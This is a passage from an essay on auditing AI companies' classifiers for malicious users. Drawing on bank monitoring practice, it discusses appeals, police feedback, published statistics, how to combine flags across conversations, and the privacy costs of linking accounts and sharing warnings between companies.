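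This is the conversational version of a bank's below-the-line test, and like that test, it can't find the 200 missed users whose scores are low. A small random sample of the remaining accounts is still worth taking because it can reveal large failures, such as a classifier that hardly works in one language.

When the police ask for a user's data, or another user reports a threat, the company can also check whether the classifier had flagged the account. Banks can run the same kind of check on their own monitoring when they receive police requests.

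Audits intrude on privacy, because employees read the conversations of people whom nobody suspects. A company can reduce the intrusion by removing names and showing reviewers only the necessary passages, though too little context makes mistakes more likely. No AI company appears to have published the results of such an audit, so we don't know how well one would work.

### Appeals, police feedback and published numbers

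Appeals help innocent users and help the company find its errors. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal and consider new evidence, such as proof of employment. Users need to know roughly why the company acted, but revealing the exact words that caused an alert would help malicious users avoid the next one.

OpenAI lets users appeal its enforcement decisions, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants for its cybersecurity programme apply again after seven days. Neither company's description of these processes gives the number of successful appeals.

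Even that number could mislead. Suppose a company restricts 1,000 innocent users and 9 malicious ones. If 100 innocent users appeal and 90 win, the company may think that 9% of its restrictions were wrong, when 99% were. Many people won't bother to appeal a minor restriction, and some won't know how, so the company should also review a random sample of restrictions that nobody appealed. People can't appeal a report that the company made secretly, so independent checks matter most for referrals.

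After a referral, the company should ask the police what they found, which banks seldom learn about their own reports. The police would only need to choose one of four options: a real threat, an innocent explanation, no investigation, or no clear answer.

The company shouldn't count every unresolved case as a false alarm. Suppose police find a real threat in 20 of 200 referrals, find an innocent explanation in 60 and can't settle the other 120. If the 80 judgements they made are right, precision is between 10% and 70%. Reporting that range is better than choosing whichever end suits the company.

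Finally, companies should publish the number of referrals alongside denominators for the same period, such as the total number of active users, alerts, human reviews and restrictions. They should also say whether they are counting messages, conversations or people. Offenders could not use these totals to work out which words to avoid.

This advice on appeals, feedback and publication is inference. The problems at banks and chemical sellers show why the information would be useful, but they don't prove that AI companies would use it well. For instance, a company that sets a target for keeping successful appeals low could meet it by rejecting more appeals.

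### Join evidence carefully

Joining conversations helps a classifier find malicious users, but it also adds up the false alerts about innocent ones. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining flags. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of an innocent user's conversations and 5% of a malicious user's. Each user has 100 conversations, and all errors are independent:

| Rule | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Likelihood ratio |
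|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flagged conversation | 99.4% | 9.5% | 10 |
| At least two flagged conversations | 96.3% | 0.46% | 207 |

Requiring two flags removes most chance errors and loses few malicious users, but it doesn't remove systematic errors. If 1% of innocent users are crime writers whose conversations trigger the classifier 5% of the time, the two-flag rule flags about 1.4% of all innocent users, and the likelihood ratio falls to 68. Most of the false alerts then concern crime writers, and more evidence of the same kind won't clear them.

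A company that links a person's conversations should account for how much that person uses the service and what kind of writing they do. It should also delete old suspicions after a fixed time unless new evidence supports them. Otherwise, someone who has used a chatbot for ten years will look more suspicious than someone who joined last week, just because the classifier has had more chances to be wrong about them.

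Linking accounts can help a company find a banned user who comes back, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. But people share computers, phone numbers and payment cards. If the company treats a shared device as proof of identity, it may ban the user's innocent brother or flatmate. A link should lead to a review of the second account, not an automatic ban.

The strongest argument for sharing evidence between companies is that a banned user can move to another provider. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) therefore suggests a central reporting system that could warn other developers. Pooling data improved detection in banking simulations, though only slightly in Project Hertha. Its benefit for conversations is unknown.

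Monitoring chatbot conversations probably intrudes on privacy more than monitoring bank transactions, because people tell chatbots about their fears, illnesses and relationships. The US Supreme Court upheld record-keeping duties for banks in 1974. But de Mello Barreto points out that courts have since given more protection to digital information that reveals a lot about a person, so they might strike down a law requiring AI companies to keep records of every conversation. He suggests that the law could instead cover only a few catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons, and include fixed dates for deleting data, independent oversight and a right for users to sue over improper access or sharing.

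A law that only required companies to report what they found would interfere less with privacy, but de Mello Barreto warns that it could encourage some companies to stop looking. They might even move to systems that prevent them from reading conversations.

Sharing warnings can also make one company's mistake look like several independent suspicions. Suppose the two-stage review puts the chance that a user is malicious at 45%, and the company warns a second company. The second company flags the user only because of this warning and reports the flag back. If the first company treats that flag as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 90, its estimate rises to 99%, although nobody has learned anything new about the user. Companies that share warnings should include the source and the original evidence. If the first company later clears the user, it should tell every company that received the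 warning.
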